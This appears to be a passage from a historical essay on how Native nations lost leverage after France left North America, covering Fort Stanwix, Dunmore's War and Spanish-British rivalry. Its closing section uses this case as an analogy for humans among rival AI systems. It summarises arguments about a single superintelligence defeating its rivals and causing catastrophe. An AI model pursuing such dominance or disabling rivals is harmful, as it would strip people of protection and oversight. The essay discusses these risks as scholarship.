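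In June 1767 Captain William Murray, the commander at Fort Pitt, went as far as he could by sending a party of soldiers and Six Nations companions to Redstone. They told the settlers to leave and burned the houses they could find. Gage expected many of them to return, but he hoped Native leaders would at least see that the army was trying.

The next year Pennsylvania threatened to execute anyone who stayed on Native land after July. A minister named John Steel took the order to Redstone. Some Mingos who came to meet him told the settlers to wait for a conference, and most did. George Croghan led the conference that spring. The chiefs asked the British to remove the settlements but would not help. A Seneca speaker, probably Guyasuta, said their young men did not want to make enemies of people who would come back as neighbours once the English had bought the country. Some Native people also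 wanted a few settlers to stay and sell them corn.

The courts were no more help than the governors. No court convicted the settlers who murdered nine Cherokees in Augusta County, Virginia, in 1765. In 1769, after the authorities caught a man accused of killing a Seneca, the Pennsylvania official James Tilghman hoped to try him "if he is not rescued". In a 1772 letter that White quotes, Johnson reported that Native people found the frontier settlers to be "a lawless sett of People, as fond of independency as themselves".

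Because colonists went unpunished, punishing Native people became dangerous. In 1767 the British jailed some Ojibwes for killing an officer's gardener. The prisoners' relatives attacked two trading boats and killed nine Englishmen and two Native people. Johnson freed the prisoners. The gardener had a long history of abusing Native people, and the British could hardly insist on a trial when they had failed to try colonists for crimes against Native people.

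### The sale at Fort Stanwix

In October 1768 Johnson met the nations at Fort Stanwix, in Oneida country, to agree on a boundary that would replace the Proclamation Line. The minutes in the Treaties Portal's *Treaty of Fort Stanwix* record 2,200 Native people there by 22 October, with more arriving. The National Park Service's *1768 Boundary Line Treaty of Fort Stanwix* puts the final number above 3,000. Ministers wanted a clear line that would end disputes and did not want much new land, but Johnson bought a great deal.

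| Issue | Johnson's orders and advice | The treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Southern end of the line | Mouth of the Great Kanawha River | Mouth of the Cherokee (now Tennessee) River |
| Northern end of the line | Owego, on the Susquehanna | Wood Creek, near Fort Stanwix |
| Whose consent to get | Every nation with a claim | Only the Six Nations signed |
| Private grants | None, since all the land should go to the Crown | A deed to a group of traders, and a request for land for Croghan |

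The Six Nations doubted that any line would hold. Their speaker told Johnson on 28 October that daily experience gave them little reason to depend on white people, who would forget their agreements "for the sake of our Lands". He then insisted that his people owned by conquest the country south of the Ohio as far as the Cherokee River, more than 600 miles downstream from the Kanawha. Johnson replied that the king did not deny the claim but had wanted to avoid a dispute with the southern nations.

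World History Commons' *Excerpts from the Treaty of Fort Stanwix (1768)* concludes that the Six Nations turned English attention away from their New York homelands by selling their claims in the Ohio country, at the expense of the Delawares and Shawnees. The minutes support this. The chiefs offered the distant south without prompting, but they argued for days over a few miles near the Oneida towns in the north, which their speaker called "full of our Towns & Villages".

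Johnson told them the payment would depend on how much land they gave up. He offered the Oneidas 500 dollars, with presents for each chief, to move the northern line west. They held out for 600 dollars on top of the private payments, and moved the line only part of the way. For the main cession the Crown paid £10,460 7s 3d in goods and cash, a little over half the yearly cost of a regiment of 500 men. Pennsylvania's commissioners agreed to pay another 10,000 dollars for the land inside their province. They also gave 500 dollars for the land of the Conestogas, the Susquehannock community that the Paxton Boys had murdered in 1763. The Six Nations told the king that what they received for the land "must be far short of its value".

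Shawnees and Delawares used much of this land, and the Cherokees also claimed part of its south. The deed names the Shawnees and Delawares among the sellers, and the minutes list one Shawnee and two Delaware leaders as present. But only six men signed, one for each of the Six Nations, and Watson finds that the Six Nations also took most of the goods. The Proclamation had not settled whose consent would count. Gage advised Johnson to consult every nation with a claim, but Johnson relied on the custom of the Covenant Chain, which let the Six Nations speak for the western nations.

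The Six Nations could no longer play Britain against France, but Johnson was still willing to treat them as the owners of the west. They had sought English protection in 1701 by deeding away western lands they did not control. In 1768 they used their claim to the west to protect their own towns, and the Shawnees and Delawares lost their hunting grounds.

Speculators helped to shape the treaty. Samuel Wharton and William Trent arrived with a list of what traders had lost in 1763 and authority to collect compensation in land. The Six Nations gave the traders a separate deed. They also asked the king to give Croghan land elsewhere if his older purchase turned out to lie in Pennsylvania. Watson argues that Johnson disobeyed his orders so that he and his friends could profit, and notes that he had agreed to represent the traders. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Fort Stanwix* also describes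 Johnson as a speculator, but adds that he wanted to keep the Six Nations dominant; a large sale in their name served that aim as well as his financial interests.

Hillsborough was furious and in January 1769 ordered Johnson to return as much of the land as he could. Johnson answered that a large cession gave settlers room and would prevent future disputes. His argument was reasonable for Redstone, where hundreds of families already lived, but poor for Kentucky, which colonists had barely begun to settle. The treaty put the Redstone families on the colonial side of the line, much as the Seneca speaker had predicted that spring. In May 1769 ministers accepted the line but refused to confirm the private grants. When Johnson offered in July 1770 to give back the land that the Cherokees claimed, the Six Nations told him that their title was "Indisputable".

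### The withdrawal from Fort Pitt

Before Hillsborough's plan, Gage had already decided that the colonies should face the consequences of provoking a war. In July 1767 he wrote of the Redstone settlers that if they brought trouble on themselves, "there is no one will greatly pity them". In November he told Johnson that if Native warriors attacked only the illegal settlements, he would not help the settlers or fight the warriors without orders from the king.

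After 1768, General Thomas Gage proposed closing Fort de Chartres, on the Mississippi, because its trade went to New Orleans and the river was eroding its foundations. He valued Fort Pitt mainly as a stop on the supply route to Fort de Chartres, so he proposed closing that too. London agreed in December 1771. According to Macmillan's *Lord Dunmore's War*, at least 10,000 people had travelled to the upper Ohio since Pontiac's War, and many relied on Fort Pitt for protection. Soldiers pulled down the fort's walls in October 1772.

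The Ohio nations had been asking the army to leave since 1758. David McClure, a clergyman who was there when it left, wrote that the warriors "could not conceal their joy". He thought the fort had restrained their raids. Watson believes the posts also restrained revenge, because a chief could report a killing to an officer instead of letting young men avenge it, and could blame the British if nothing happened. Gage did not want to lose this contact entirely, so he offered Croghan and the Indian agent Alexander McKee houses at the fort. But neither man had soldiers, and the settlers stayed.

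### The Shawnees look for allies

The Shawnees began gathering allies before the Fort Stanwix council was over. On 29 October 1768 several Six Nations chiefs told Johnson about belts the Shawnees had brought. The messages recalled an old agreement among the nations to attack the English together if they grew too powerful, reported promises of help from the French and Spanish, and called the nations to a meeting on the Mississippi. Some nations were waiting for the outcome of the council before deciding what to do. A week later Johnson warned the Shawnees and Delawares not to believe stories about French fleets.

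After the treaty, the Shawnees won over the Miamis, the Illinois and others. In 1770 these nations met at the Shawnee town of Chillicothe and agreed to seek peace with the Creeks and Cherokees so that northern and southern warriors could resist the British together. Johnson worked against this effort through the Wyandots and used fear of a war with the Six Nations to keep other nations from joining.

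His success weakened Hillsborough's plan, because ministers were counting on the threat of Native attack to make the colonies careful. Watson calls this a dilemma of Britain's own making, since ministers wanted Native resistance to check colonial growth but feared letting the nations become strong enough to provide it.

### Dunmore's War

Virginia's leaders saw a war with the Shawnees as a way to get land. Lord Dunmore, the governor, offered 200,000 acres to veterans of the Seven Years' War, and in 1772 and 1773 he sent out surveyors, some of them close to Shawnee settlements on the Scioto River. The Shawnees complained at Pittsburgh but kept the peace.

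In 1774 Virginians seized what remained of Fort Pitt, rebuilt it and named it after Dunmore. In *Lord Dunmore's Proclamation*, dated 5 May 1774, he gave Pennsylvania's rival claim to Pittsburgh as his first reason for raising men and danger from Native people as his second, though he later described the fort as a temporary defence for terrified settlers. Some Virginians were already calling for war. An anonymous newspaper letter of 24 March, reproduced in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Open Letter to Lord Dunmore*, urged him to strike first.

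The killings grew worse in late April. Colonists shot two Native men, a Shawnee and a Delaware, who were travelling by canoe with a white man. Both Watson and Dunmore blame Michael Cresap, a trader. Soon afterwards, two colonists named Baker and Greathouse invited members of a Native party across the Ohio to drink, murdered them once they were drunk, and then killed others who came looking for their friends. By Dunmore's account, eight people died, two of them women.

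Dunmore's *Affairs in Virginia; The Indian Expedition* is his report to Lord Dartmouth, who had succeeded Hillsborough and had already criticised Dunmore. He lists about 30 people whom Native attackers had killed between 1765 and 1773. He also claims that no Virginian had killed a Native person in those years, but Virginians had murdered nine Cherokees in 1765. He leaves the surveyors out of his account of how the war began. Watson argues that Dunmore fought the Shawnees to secure Virginia's land claims against both them and Pennsylvania.

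Dunmore also wrote that magistrates could not "in the least restrain" the frontiersmen, and that his reward of £100 for one murderer had produced nothing. This excuse suited him because he wanted the land, but it matches what Fauquier had said seven years earlier, so Dunmore probably could not have controlled Virginia's frontier population even if he had tried.

On 10 June, Lord Dunmore announced that there was no more hope of peace (*Circular letter of Lord Dunmore, sent to the county-lieutenants*). He raised about 2,400 militiamen. The Shawnees asked other nations for help and warned them that all the colonies would attack next, but few came. The Delawares stayed friendly to Virginia, and their leader White Eyes went with Dunmore's army.

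Johnson died on 11 July while holding a council with the Six Nations. His son-in-law Guy Johnson took over and persuaded them to send belts urging other nations to stay out of the war. He told them it was a quarrel between some Virginians and a nation that "deserved to Suffer" for neglecting the confederacy's councils. British troops did not fight on either side, but the Indian Department, in acting to prevent a general war, helped Virginia by isolating its enemy.

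On 10 October nearly 500 warriors crossed the Ohio and attacked one column of the Virginian army at Point Pleasant, at the mouth of the Great Kanawha. Dunmore reported that about 50 Virginians were killed and 80 wounded, and that the nations counted about 30 of their own dead. The warriors retreated across the river that night and soon asked for peace.

In the Treaty of Camp Charlotte, the Shawnees agreed to return all captives and stolen horses, leave boats on the Ohio alone, accept whatever trade rules the king might later make, and hand over hostages. They also agreed not to hunt south of the Ohio. Dunmore's report does not mention a land cession, but Watson writes that some of the Shawnees recognised Virginia's claim to Kentucky. Because the Shawnees used Kentucky mainly for hunting, the hunting ban had much the same effect on them as a cession. The Six Nations had sold that land on condition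 that warriors "of every Nation" could go on hunting there, a right that lasted six years.

Many Virginians considered the war a victory. Hillsborough had assumed that a colony would avoid a war if it had to pay for it, but for Virginia the land was worth more than the cost of fighting an isolated nation.

### The Quebec Act

In June 1774 Parliament extended the province of Quebec south to the Ohio and west to the Mississippi. Quebec had no elected assembly, so the Crown could govern the region through Governor Guy Carleton and an appointed council, without asking colonial legislators for laws or money.

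Ministers had first planned the Quebec Act to give a workable legal system to French Catholic subjects, including the villagers of the Illinois country, whom the Proclamation had left without civil government. After the Boston Tea Party of December 1773, they also saw the new boundary as a way to discourage settlers. Dartmouth and Alexander Wedderburn, the solicitor general, expected few Protestant colonists to move to a place under French law.

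The colonies' neglect of the fur trade since 1768 and the older problem of how to govern the French explain why the government took back control of the frontier better than Dunmore's War does. Watson calls the war the "final straw," but Parliament passed the Quebec Act before Dunmore's army marched.

The war may have influenced the instructions that Carleton received in January 1775. These instructions revived much of the Plan of 1764, including the commissaries and Native testimony in court, and made Indian agents justices of the peace. Gage had recommended many of these measures, and he was in England while ministers worked on the Act.

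Quebec's new boundary stopped at the Ohio, so Kentucky remained outside the province. The Quebec Act came into force on 1 May 1775, twelve days after British soldiers and Massachusetts militiamen began fighting near Boston. That summer, according to Macmillan, colonists founded perhaps a dozen new towns beyond the Proclamation Line.

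## Whether the end of rivalry caused the losses, and how fast they came

Eight weeks after France surrendered Canada, Amherst told an officer to give Native people as little gunpowder as he could. The Shawnees did not lose their hunting grounds in Kentucky for another fourteen years. Losses so far apart in time probably had more than one cause. Besides the departure of the French, historians can point to Britain's war debt, Amherst's character, the number of settlers and the divisions among Native nations. The dates of the losses help to separate these explanations, as do comparisons with places where two empires kept competing after 1763.

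### How long each concession lasted

The times in brackets run from the surrender of Montreal on 8 September 1760.

| Concession | First weakened | Restored | Weakened again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | November 1760 (8 weeks) | Probably 1765, as trade reopened (about 5 years) | No clear date |
| Presents | February 1761 (5½ months) | July 1764 (3 years 11 months) | April 1768 (7 years 7 months) |
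| Withdrawal of forts from the Ohio country | 1759, with the building of Fort Pitt (before the surrender) | October 1772, when the army left Fort Pitt (12 years 1 month) | 1774, when Virginians seized the site (over 13 years) |
| Protection of land | Autumn 1768, at Fort Stanwix (8 years) | June 1774, north of the Ohio only (13 years 9 months) | October 1774, in Kentucky (14 years 1 month) |
| Settlement of killings by custom | June 1760, with Amherst's first order for a court martial (3 months before the surrender) | From 1764 (about 4 years) | By January 1768, when Frederick Stump escaped trial (7 years 4 months) |

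Some of these dates mark changes that happened gradually. Frontier juries, for example, were already refusing to convict colonists before Stump escaped, and officers kept giving some presents after 1768.

Amherst cut gunpowder and presents about two years before France signed away its claims, when diplomats might still have returned Canada to France. The British did not promise regular presents again for almost three and a half years, after Gage had replaced Amherst. Johnson restored them, but less than four years later Lord Hillsborough abolished the commissaries who handed out many of them.

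The speed of each loss depended partly on who had to act. One general could stop presents by letter, but taking land required speculators, a nation willing to sell, an official willing to buy and ministers who would accept the result. Ministers also tried at first to limit the taking of land. They restricted grants fifteen months after the surrender and drew the Proclamation Line three years after it. The line lasted about five years before the Treaty of Fort Stanwix breached it.

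If the end of rivalry was the main cause, the concessions should have weakened soon after the French left and stayed weak until another empire arrived. Powder and presents fit the first half of this prediction very well, and Amherst said he expected the powder policy to work because there was no other supplier. Fort Pitt also fits if the end of the rivalry is dated locally. On the upper Ohio, the rivalry was nearly over by November 1758, when the French blew up Fort Duquesne, and the British began building their much larger fort there the next year. The court martial order of June 1760 fits less well, because a French army was still in the field.

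The restorations of 1764 are harder to explain by imperial rivalry, because no second empire had returned to the Great Lakes. Pontiac's War had shown the British how much harm fighting could do them, and in the bargaining model that is enough to bring back some concessions. The cuts of 1768 also need another explanation, because no rival left that year.

### Debt, Amherst, settlers and divisions

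A government driven mainly by debt would have cut its most expensive concessions and kept the cheap ones. Britain's behaviour in 1761 fits this pattern, since Amherst stopped presents while ministers protected land at little cost to the Treasury. The cuts of 1768 fit even better, because Hillsborough gave expense as a reason and colonists had defeated the taxes that might have paid for the frontier. But Amherst also withheld powder, which was cheap, to keep Native people from doing harm.

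Debt also doesn't explain why British officers started giving presents again in 1764, when Britain owed nearly twice what it had owed before the Seven Years' War. The Star Tribune's review, *'Masters of Empire,' by Michael A. McDonnell*, reports McDonnell's finding that Britain spent nearly as much on presents to regain a post among the Anishinaabeg (the Odawas, Ojibwes and Potawatomis) as the Stamp Act would raise. He presumably means the revenue that ministers expected, since colonists stopped them from collecting much. Nadeau's (2016) review of the book, *Masters of Empire*, reports that Parliament allocated an extra £20,000 a year to Native affairs, but that is probably the Board of Trade's estimate for its Plan of 1764, which Parliament never funded. Even without that money, officers were spending more on presents when the debt was near its height, so fear of another war must have outweighed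 the wish to save.

Amherst's character explains much of what happened while he was in command. Watson attributes his policy to a belief that strict treatment would turn Native people into hard-working vassals of the empire. Gage also had no French rival and had to hold the west with a small army, but he chose to hear complaints and deal with them where he could. Watson also finds that several of Amherst's own officers disagreed with him, so another general could well have kept giving presents in 1761. The comparison with Gage is somewhat unfair to Amherst, because Gage took over after Pontiac's War had shown the harm Amherst's approach could do.

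A leader's character mattered most when nothing constrained him. Louis XIV disliked presents as much as Amherst did, but he was competing with Britain and ended up paying more. Amherst's opinions also cannot explain why ministers decided in 1768 to stop paying for the commissaries. He had been gone for over four years by then, and Gage, who had restored the presents, was in command.

If settlers were the main cause of the losses, the nations closest to them should have lost the most, especially land. This fits the Ohio country, where hundreds of families were squatting south of Fort Pitt before Johnson bought the land they occupied. Few British farmers lived around Detroit and Michilimackinac, and the nations there kept nearly all their land. They still lost gunpowder and presents, so settlers had little to do with those first cuts.

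Settlers could also take Native land while France and Britain were still rivals. Pennsylvania's proprietors took the Delawares' eastern homeland through the Walking Purchase of 1737. The historian Elizabeth Ellis describes a French example in the Ben Franklin's World interview *Liz Ellis, The Great Power of Small Native Nations* (2022). In 1726 about 150 French settlers and 74 enslaved Africans lived beside 1,750 Natchez on the lower Mississippi. By 1729 there were 400 settlers and 180 enslaved Africans, and the local commander ordered one Natchez village off its land because he wanted it for tobacco. The Natchez attacked, and the war that followed killed several hundred colonists and destroyed the Natchez as a power in the region. The French enslaved about 400 of them and shipped 300 to the Caribbean.

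Competition between empires helped some nations more than others. France's need for allies did not protect the Natchez once French colonists wanted their fields. But the French needed the Choctaws, a much larger nation, to win the war that followed, and Ellis says that afterwards the French could do little that the Choctaws disliked.

The French departure made it easier for colonists to settle the Ohio country. In the 1750s, warriors allied with France had driven settlers back over the mountains. After 1758, Forbes's road gave settlers a way west, and no French post was supplying raids against them. The number of settlers was therefore partly a result of the French defeat. It was also partly a separate cause of Native losses, because many colonists had wanted western land before the war, and a French victory might only have delayed the pressure.

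Divisions among the nations explain who bore the losses better than they explain when the losses began. The Six Nations sold the Shawnees' hunting grounds in 1768, and Johnson's officials kept other nations from helping the Shawnees in 1774. But Amherst's cuts in 1760 and 1761 affected Britain's Mohawk allies as well as the Odawas, who had fought for France. The nations were also already divided when both empires were competing for their support, as the attack on Pickawillany showed.

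At first, the French defeat seems to have brought many nations closer together. Nadeau quotes Johnson's observation that they now wanted to "strengthen their mutual Compacts and alliances". But a nation could also benefit from division. In 1763 the Odawas at Michilimackinac protected British soldiers from the Ojibwes who had taken the fort, although the British had neglected both nations. Nadeau reports that McDonnell sees this as a calculated move that showed the British how much they needed the Odawas, and the British later had to renegotiate their place at Michilimackinac.

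Each explanation therefore fits some losses better than others. Amherst wanted to cut gunpowder and presents, and he could because the French had gone. The Ohio lands were lost mainly because settlers and speculators wanted them and the Six Nations were willing to sell. By 1768 the British government, short of money, was also giving up trying to police the frontier.

### Britain and Spain on the Mississippi

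France gave Louisiana west of the Mississippi to Spain, while Britain took nearly everything to the east. Nations near the river could still deal with two empires after 1763, so they are the best available comparison with the nations around the Great Lakes.

Antonio de Ulloa, the first Spanish governor, arrived in 1766 and tried a policy similar to Amherst's limits on gunpowder. González López-Briones finds in *Trade, Presents and Mixed Results* that Ulloa told officials not to supply Native people with firearms. The policy failed because the Osages, who lived on the Missouri, could get guns from British traders across the Mississippi. Amherst had expected his own policy to succeed because nobody else could supply the nations near his posts. The Osage case supports his reasoning that a rival supplier would undermine such a policy, though he was badly wrong about what the nations would do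 next.

Spanish officials also banned trade with the Osages to punish them for robbing and killing hunters. The bans did not last, partly because St Louis merchants earned about half their income from the Osages. Francisco Riu, a Spanish commandant, reported that he had prevented a war by restoring trading licences. He also persuaded an Osage village to replace its British flag with a Spanish one.

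The Osages would have been hard to control even without the British. In 1754 the French governor counted more than 850 Osage warriors, and their villages were far from any fort. The Quapaws are a better test of whether British competition mattered, because they had only 176 men in 1777 and lived beside Arkansas Post, a small fort near the mouth of the Arkansas River. According to the National Park Service's *The Arkansas Post Story*, Spain kept up the French system of presents and trade there because British traders were competing from the east bank of the Mississippi.

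In 1764 Quapaw chiefs went to New Orleans and asked the French governor not to hand them over to Spain. He could not help, so they made use of the British. In 1769 a British trader known only as Magdelon set up a post across the river, then visited the Quapaw villages, bringing liquor and talking of driving the Spanish out. The next year the Quapaw chief Angaska accepted a British medal, and another chief let 5,000 deerskins go to the British. Within a year, Spain replaced the commandant, whom the Quapaws disliked.

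In June 1772 the new commandant, Fernando de Leyba, arrested his own interpreter, Nicolas Labauxiere, as a British agent. The Quapaws regarded Labauxiere almost as one of their own, and that night they surrounded the fort to get him released and threatened to kill everyone in it. The threat forced de Leyba to hand out presents, and the Quapaws left, but he kept Labauxiere prisoner and later sent him downriver for trial.

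Spanish officers could sometimes compete with Britain by looking strong. In 1774 three Englishmen who had married Quapaw women told their neighbours that the fort's rotten walls proved Britain would soon take the province. The Spanish officer De Leyba repaired the stockade, called a council and fired three cannon. The Quapaws then expelled the Englishmen. But having a second empire nearby could also hurt the Quapaws. By 1775 hunters from a new British settlement across the river were frightening away their game.

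Several dozen peoples whom the French called the *petites nations*, or small nations, lived farther south. 64 Parishes' *Les Petites Nations* describes how most of those that survived moved close to the Mississippi after 1763 and crossed it to hunt and trade. Officials on both sides feared another war between the empires, so they tolerated leaders who had ties to both and gave them good terms of trade. The Tunicas, with only about 100 people, remained important in the region's diplomacy. They were far weaker than the Delawares or Shawnees, so their ability to do harm cannot explain all the favour they received.

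Ellis gives more weight to the number of settlers. When the French left, their part of the lower Mississippi valley had only about 4,000 French settlers and 5,000 enslaved Africans. She argues that French, Spanish and British officials all needed the consent of Native nations until the 1780s or 1790s. In 1764 British troops set off up the river for the Illinois country without negotiating with the Tunicas. The Tunicas and their Avoyel and Choctaw allies attacked the troops and forced them back to New Orleans, and the British then had to bargain. Spain had not yet taken over Louisiana, so the Tunicas did not owe this success to Spanish competition.

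These nations had two advantages, few settlers nearby and two empires to deal with, so their treatment cannot show exactly how much each one mattered. Later events in the Arkansas valley help to separate them. The United States bought Louisiana in 1803, which removed Spain and France as alternatives, but the nations of the valley did not lose their power at once. Commonplace's *Quapaw Diplomacy and Osage Empire*, a review of Kathleen DuVal's book on the region, says that the direct challenge to Native control there came from immigrants, the first large group of whom were Cherokee, rather than from the British victory over France or the American purchase.

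McDonnell (2008), in a review of DuVal's *The Native Ground*, puts the number of Cherokee arrivals at about 5,000 between 1790 and 1820. The Cherokees fought the Osages for about ten years and drew the United States government in on their side. Larger numbers of white settlers followed, and neither Quapaw diplomacy nor Osage force could stop them. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Native nations had lost control of the valley. The loss of land therefore seems to have depended more on the number of settlers than on the number of empires. The failed ban on firearms shows that a second empire mattered more for trade goods, because a nation could get them from another supplier.

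### The Creeks and Cherokees

The large southern nations had less foreign support than the nations on the Mississippi. In 1763 Britain took Florida from Spain and Mobile from France, which left the Creeks with British colonies on three sides. Some Creeks kept in touch with Cuba through Spanish fishermen who visited the Florida coast, but Cuba could not replace the nearby French and Spanish posts they had lost. The Cherokees had already fought Britain with little help from France and lost by 1761.

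In 1773 Creek and Cherokee leaders ceded around two million acres in Georgia to clear their debts to British traders. This roughly fits the expected effect of losing a second empire to trade with, since indebted hunters had few other places to sell their skins. But Georgia's population was growing, and its governor and traders both wanted the land, so pressure from settlers may explain the cession just as well.

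The Cherokees still had some influence over British policy, since Johnson offered in 1770 to return the part of the Fort Stanwix purchase that they claimed. On the lower Mississippi, British and Spanish officials worried about a war with the Creeks. The southern nations, like the nations of the lakes, could still restrain a single empire somewhat by threatening it, but the threat did not keep colonists off their land.

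The return of a second power helped the Creeks. In 1783 Britain gave up its claims to their country without consulting them, and Spain recovered Florida. *The American Revolution in Indian country* (Calloway, 1995) describes how the Creek leader Alexander McGillivray told Spanish officials that his people were free to choose their allies. He asked for Spain's protection and made it clear he would go to the Americans for trade if necessary. Spain secretly encouraged and helped the Creeks to limit American expansion.

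### The Revolution and the second bidder

In 1775 the northern nations again had two powers competing for them. Many leaders hoped to stay neutral, as the Six Nations had done after 1701, and at first neutrality suited both the British and the Americans. If competition led rival powers to offer more for Native support, British presents should have increased once the Crown needed warriors.

British gifts to Native allies almost certainly increased during the American Revolution, because the Crown now had to arm warriors and help feed their families from posts such as Niagara and Detroit. But an increase would not prove much about the effect of competition, because the British would have had to supply warriors even if the Americans had offered them nothing. The French had also spent heavily on their allies in 1747, mainly on war parties. To isolate the effect of competition, historians would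 need to compare what the British gave to peoples whom both sides courted with what they gave to loyal allies whom the Americans did not court.

In a treaty signed at Fort Pitt in September 1778, the United States promised the Delawares trade goods, guaranteed their land and suggested that they might one day lead a state with its own representative in Congress. Britain had offered them nothing like this when it was the only power in the Ohio country. But Congress had little money for goods and could not control the frontier. In 1782 American militiamen at Gnadenhutten murdered Moravian Delawares, who were Christians and had not fought in the war. The commander at Fort Pitt, William Irvine, warned his wife to keep her opinion of the massacre to herself because so many of his neighbours hated Native people.

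Rivalry helped the nations fight. According to Calloway, the western nations were holding their own in 1782, when they beat American forces at Blue Licks and Sandusky. Then Britain made peace and transferred their country to the United States in a treaty that did not mention them. Calloway argues that the peace hurt them more than any American campaign, because it left them without allies or room for diplomacy.

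American leaders immediately claimed the rights of conquerors. General Philip Schuyler told the Six Nations, "We are now Masters of this Island", in words very close to those Gage had used about the British in 1764. The British also quickly became less generous at one post, Michilimackinac. In September 1784, a year after the final treaty, Captain Daniel Robertson refused the Ojibwe chief Matchekwis's request for presents there. Matchekwis called the British liars who had encouraged his people to fight and now let them starve.

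The pattern resembles 1760, but the second rivalry did not end as completely as the first. The British distrusted the new republic and wanted to keep their influence and trade in the west, so they held on to Michilimackinac and other posts they had agreed to hand over. Most of their officers thought it wise to keep supplying the nations. This support was unreliable because Britain wanted to avoid another war with the United States, but it gave the nations an ally of sorts, which they had not had in 1761.

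Settlers moved west before the empires had resolved their disputes. Calloway reports that the white population of Pennsylvania's three western counties rose by 87 per cent between 1783 and 1790. In 1784, Iroquois, Shawnees and others told the Spanish governor at St Louis that the Americans were spreading through the Ohio country "like a plague of locusts". They had another European official to appeal to, but he was hundreds of miles from the settlers' farms.

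### Borderlands and their critics

The best-known general account of imperial rivalry is the 1999 article *From Borderlands to Borders* by Adelman and Aron. They call a place where peoples met without clear boundaries a "frontier" and reserve "borderland" for land that rival empires were contesting. They argue that Native people in borderlands could turn the empires away from their original plans and build trade, diplomacy and families on more equal terms. Their examples are the Great Lakes, the lower Missouri valley and the country around the Rio Grande.

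In Adelman and Aron's account, borderlands became "bordered lands" as nation-states replaced the competing empires. These states drew firm boundaries, and Native people could no longer live independently between them. Adelman and Aron thus treat the rivalry itself as a cause of good relations, and disagree with historians who explained the differences between frontiers solely by what each empire had wanted when it arrived. France's desire for furs, for example, might explain why the French treated the lakes nations well, but not why French presents grew when war with Britain seemed near.

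The most important criticism concerns where Native power came from. Hämäläinen and Truett (2011), in *On Borderlands*, credit Adelman and Aron with a compelling story but object to definitions of borderlands in which Native people have room to act only because empires have stalled or are fighting each other. Hämäläinen and Truett want historians to ask how Native nations created borderlands. They also compare Adelman and Aron's story with Frederick Jackson Turner's 1893 account of the American frontier, because both end with a nation-state closing off the land.

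The examples of the Osages and Tunicas support this criticism, since both nations controlled territory that Europeans could not cross safely. In the 1750s, France and Britain competed for the Ohio nations because those nations' warriors could decide who held the forks of the Ohio. The rivalry helped the Ohio nations only because they had this power.

In the bargaining model, though, a nation's strength helps determine how much its support is worth to an empire, while a rival bid determines how much of that value the nation can collect. Ulloa's firearms ban illustrates the difference. The Osages were strong enough to worry Spain, but they got their guns because Britain was on the other side of the river. Hämäläinen and Truett are right that rivalry did not create Native power, but it often increased what nations could gain from that power, as Adelman and Aron argue.

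Adelman and Aron's scheme fits the Great Lakes less well between 1760 and 1775. Britain had no imperial rival within easy reach, yet Gage and Johnson returned to presents and mediation. Some competition may have survived there. Nadeau reports McDonnell's argument that the Odawas opened contacts with Spanish Louisiana and used them to press the British for the terms they had enjoyed under France. Governor Carleton of Quebec then had to act much like Onontio, and Canadians could trade in the upper country again. The Odawas also told British officers that France could take back the interior "with great ease" because the colonists were so divided.

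Spain cannot have caused the first restorations, because Johnson promised presents at Niagara two years before Ulloa reached Louisiana, but it may have helped sustain them later. Contacts with Spain were easier to use at Michilimackinac than in the Ohio country, where the losses of 1768 to 1774 were worst.

### When Native leverage ended

Gage thought the French defeat had broken the balance of power, which would date the end of Native leverage to between 1760 and 1763. The historian David Nichols, in Tran's summary, by contrast treats 1763 as the high point of Native power around the lakes, because warriors from many nations could coordinate their attacks well and were clearly still the strongest force in the region. He thinks the balance tipped only after 1795, by which time the United States had defeated a confederacy of Ohio valley and lakes nations.

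Richard White ends his history of the middle ground in 1815, after the last war in which Britain fought beside the Great Lakes nations. Nadeau quotes Pekka Hämäläinen's claim that the Comanches of the southern plains held off Americans and Europeans "well into the late nineteenth century". The Comanches built their own empire and had little to do with the surrender at Montreal, so their history shows that 1763 was not a turning point for the whole continent, but it cannot show that 1763 made little difference around the Great Lakes.

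These historians are partly measuring different things. Nichols looks mainly at whether the nations could fight and stay independent, and in that sense they were very strong in 1763. Measured by what an empire would give them for peace, they had already lost a great deal, and the war won back only part of it.

The date also depends on who was trying to take control. Hinderaker (1997) argues in *Elusive Empires* that France and Britain failed in the Ohio valley because they tried to govern it from the centre and people living there resisted or changed their plans. The United States succeeded. Gage's army had tried to hold settlers back with few soldiers and no courts, but after 1783 the American government needed to sell Native land to pay its debts, and its citizens were eager to occupy it.

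Even the United States often had to bargain. Tran reports Nichols's finding that in the 1830s the government could not remove the nations of the lakes by force alone. It also used fraud, economic pressure and large yearly payments, and Native leaders used the negotiations to delay and to ask for more. By 1870, perhaps half of the lakes peoples still lived in their homelands or had returned to them. The Odawas of Michilimackinac bought land and sought American citizenship, and in 1855 they won the right to stay in Michigan permanently. The Shawnees, by contrast, had lost Kentucky in 1774, when the Odawas' country still had few settlers.

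## The case as an analogue for humans and rival AI systems

Some people who study the risks of advanced AI hope that humans would be safer among several powerful AI systems than under one. Each system might want human help against the others, and so have a reason to treat people well. If nothing else protected people, they would lose that safety once one system defeated its rivals or the rivals came to terms. The nations of the Great Lakes faced a similar change in 1760, when the French surrender left them facing a single empire. Writers on AI have used colonial history to argue both for and against relying on rivalry.

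### The case for several systems

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the hope in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. They compare a "unipolar" future, in which a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) prevails, with a "multipolar" one in which many share power. Suppose each new system has a one in ten chance of being aligned, meaning that its goals match humanity's. A single ruling system would then probably be unfriendly, but about a tenth of a large population would be friendly, so humans would almost certainly have some advocates. People might also join a coalition with unfriendly systems, as small states do in international politics. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that humans could die as bystanders in a long war between AI systems, but they tentatively prefer many systems to one.

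Friendly AI systems might not be able to protect anyone, just as British trading partners did not save Pickawillany. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that some attacks are much harder to stop than to carry out. They give the example of an engineered virus, since people would need months or years to test and manufacture a vaccine even with a friendly superintelligence helping them.

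The rivalry also has to last. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first powerful system tries to disable its rivals before they can defend themselves. It succeeds if its attack takes less time than the second system's lag behind it plus the time the second system needs to build a defence. Someone confident that the lag will be months, while attacks and defences take days, might put the chance of a single winner at 92 per cent or more. If attacks take about twice as long as the lag and defences are quick, the chance can fall below 1 per cent. They provisionally give fairly high odds to long lags and to slow defences, and either would produce a single winner. The Six Nations had almost sixty years after 1701 to practise dealing with two empires, but humans might have only as long as the second system takes to catch up with the first.

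### Colonial history in the AI debate

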